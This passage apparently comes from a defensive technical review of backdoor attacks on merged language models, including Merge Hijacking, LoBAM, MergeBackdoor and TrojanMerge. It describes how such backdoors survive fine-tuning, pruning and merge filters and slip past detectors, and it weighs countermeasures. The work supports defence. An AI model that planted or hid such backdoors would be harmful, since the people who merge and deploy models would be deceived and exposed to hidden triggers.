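A user with some clean data can also try to repair a language model after merging. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a merged Llama-3-8B on 100 clean examples from each of its three tasks, then pruned every layer at a ratio of 20%. Merge Hijacking's success rate stayed at 100% on all three tasks after each step. Performance on paraphrases fell from 74.4% to 71.6% and rose slightly on the other two tasks.

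They think this is because pruning the backdoor vector by magnitude and scaling it up makes it robust, but they didn't test that explanation. They could easily have run the same repair on a weaker version of the attack. Without scaling, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time on two of the three tasks, so those tasks could have shown whether scaling protects the backdoor.

There are simpler explanations. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them has little direct effect on how the model responds to it. The pruning was also mild compared with TIES, which discards 80% of each task vector at its recommended setting. And if the pruning removed the smallest weights in the merged model, it didn't target the changes made by fine-tuning, most of which are tiny compared with the weights they alter.

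### What a user can do now

The person merging can merge the same models with several filters and several random masks, then look more closely at inputs on which the merges disagree. This can help because the choice of merge algorithm can make a large difference to an imperfect backdoor. In the *RogueMerge* experiments, for example, LoBAM was about twice as successful on the other contributors' tasks under DELLA as under the plain sum.

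Random masks can expose a backdoor that depends on very few weights, since its survival varies from draw to draw. For the earlier example of ten weights and a drop rate of 0.9, the backdoor fails in about 35% of draws. With five merges, the chance that it works in some and fails in others is

$$1 - 0.35^5 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88.$$

Comparing merges this way has two serious limits. First, the user doesn't know the trigger, and a backdoored merge behaves like a clean one on ordinary inputs, so she can only compare the merges on inputs that might contain a trigger, such as real queries with odd strings in them. Second, a strong backdoor spread over a thousand weights works in every merge, so the merges won't disagree. Trying many settings is also slow. Wang and colleagues warn that their TIES experiments take a long time because there are so many combinations of settings, and they suggest a coarser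 search when computing resources are short.

**Simple checks before merging catch careless attackers.** Running each model on its advertised task would have exposed LoBAM on Llama-3-8B. Comparing the lengths of the task vectors should expose a LoBAM image model among clean LoRA models. Norm clipping, which shortens any task vector longer than a set limit, removed the RogueMerge backdoor only at the tightest limit tested.

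Better attacks pass these checks. Merge Hijacking's models matched clean specialists on the carrier task. MergeBackdoor's models contain no working backdoor until someone merges them, and Wang and colleagues found that even detectors given the most information failed to flag them. TrojanMerge's altered models also look harmless individually. MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge both need at least two malicious models in the same merge, so not merging several models from the same uploader makes these attacks harder, though an attacker can open more than one account.

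Wang and colleagues recommend also checking the model after merging, which is the only stage at which MergeBackdoor can be detected. Yuan and colleagues tried two defences that run while the merged model is in use.

- Having GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase every input lowered Merge Hijacking's success from 100% to between 38% and 45%, with little effect on ordinary performance. It adds a second model's running costs to every query.
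- CLEANGEN compares the model's output with that of a reference model and replaces suspicious words. It lowered success to 0% when the attacker's output was a fixed word, but only to about 70% when the attack flipped the answer. It also cut accuracy on hate speech from 84.8% to 56.8% in the fixed-word case.

TIES and DARE can't be relied on for security. In the defence tests above, BadMerging's success rate stayed above 96% and varied by only about three points between a simple average, TIES and DELLA. The evidence on DARE is thinner, but moderate drop rates lowered Merge Hijacking's success rate by only a few points. TIES weakened some ordinary backdoors and strengthened others, so a user can't tell in advance what effect a filter will have. She can choose among these methods for accuracy, but leaving out a doubtful model protects her more reliably than any trimming or drop rate.
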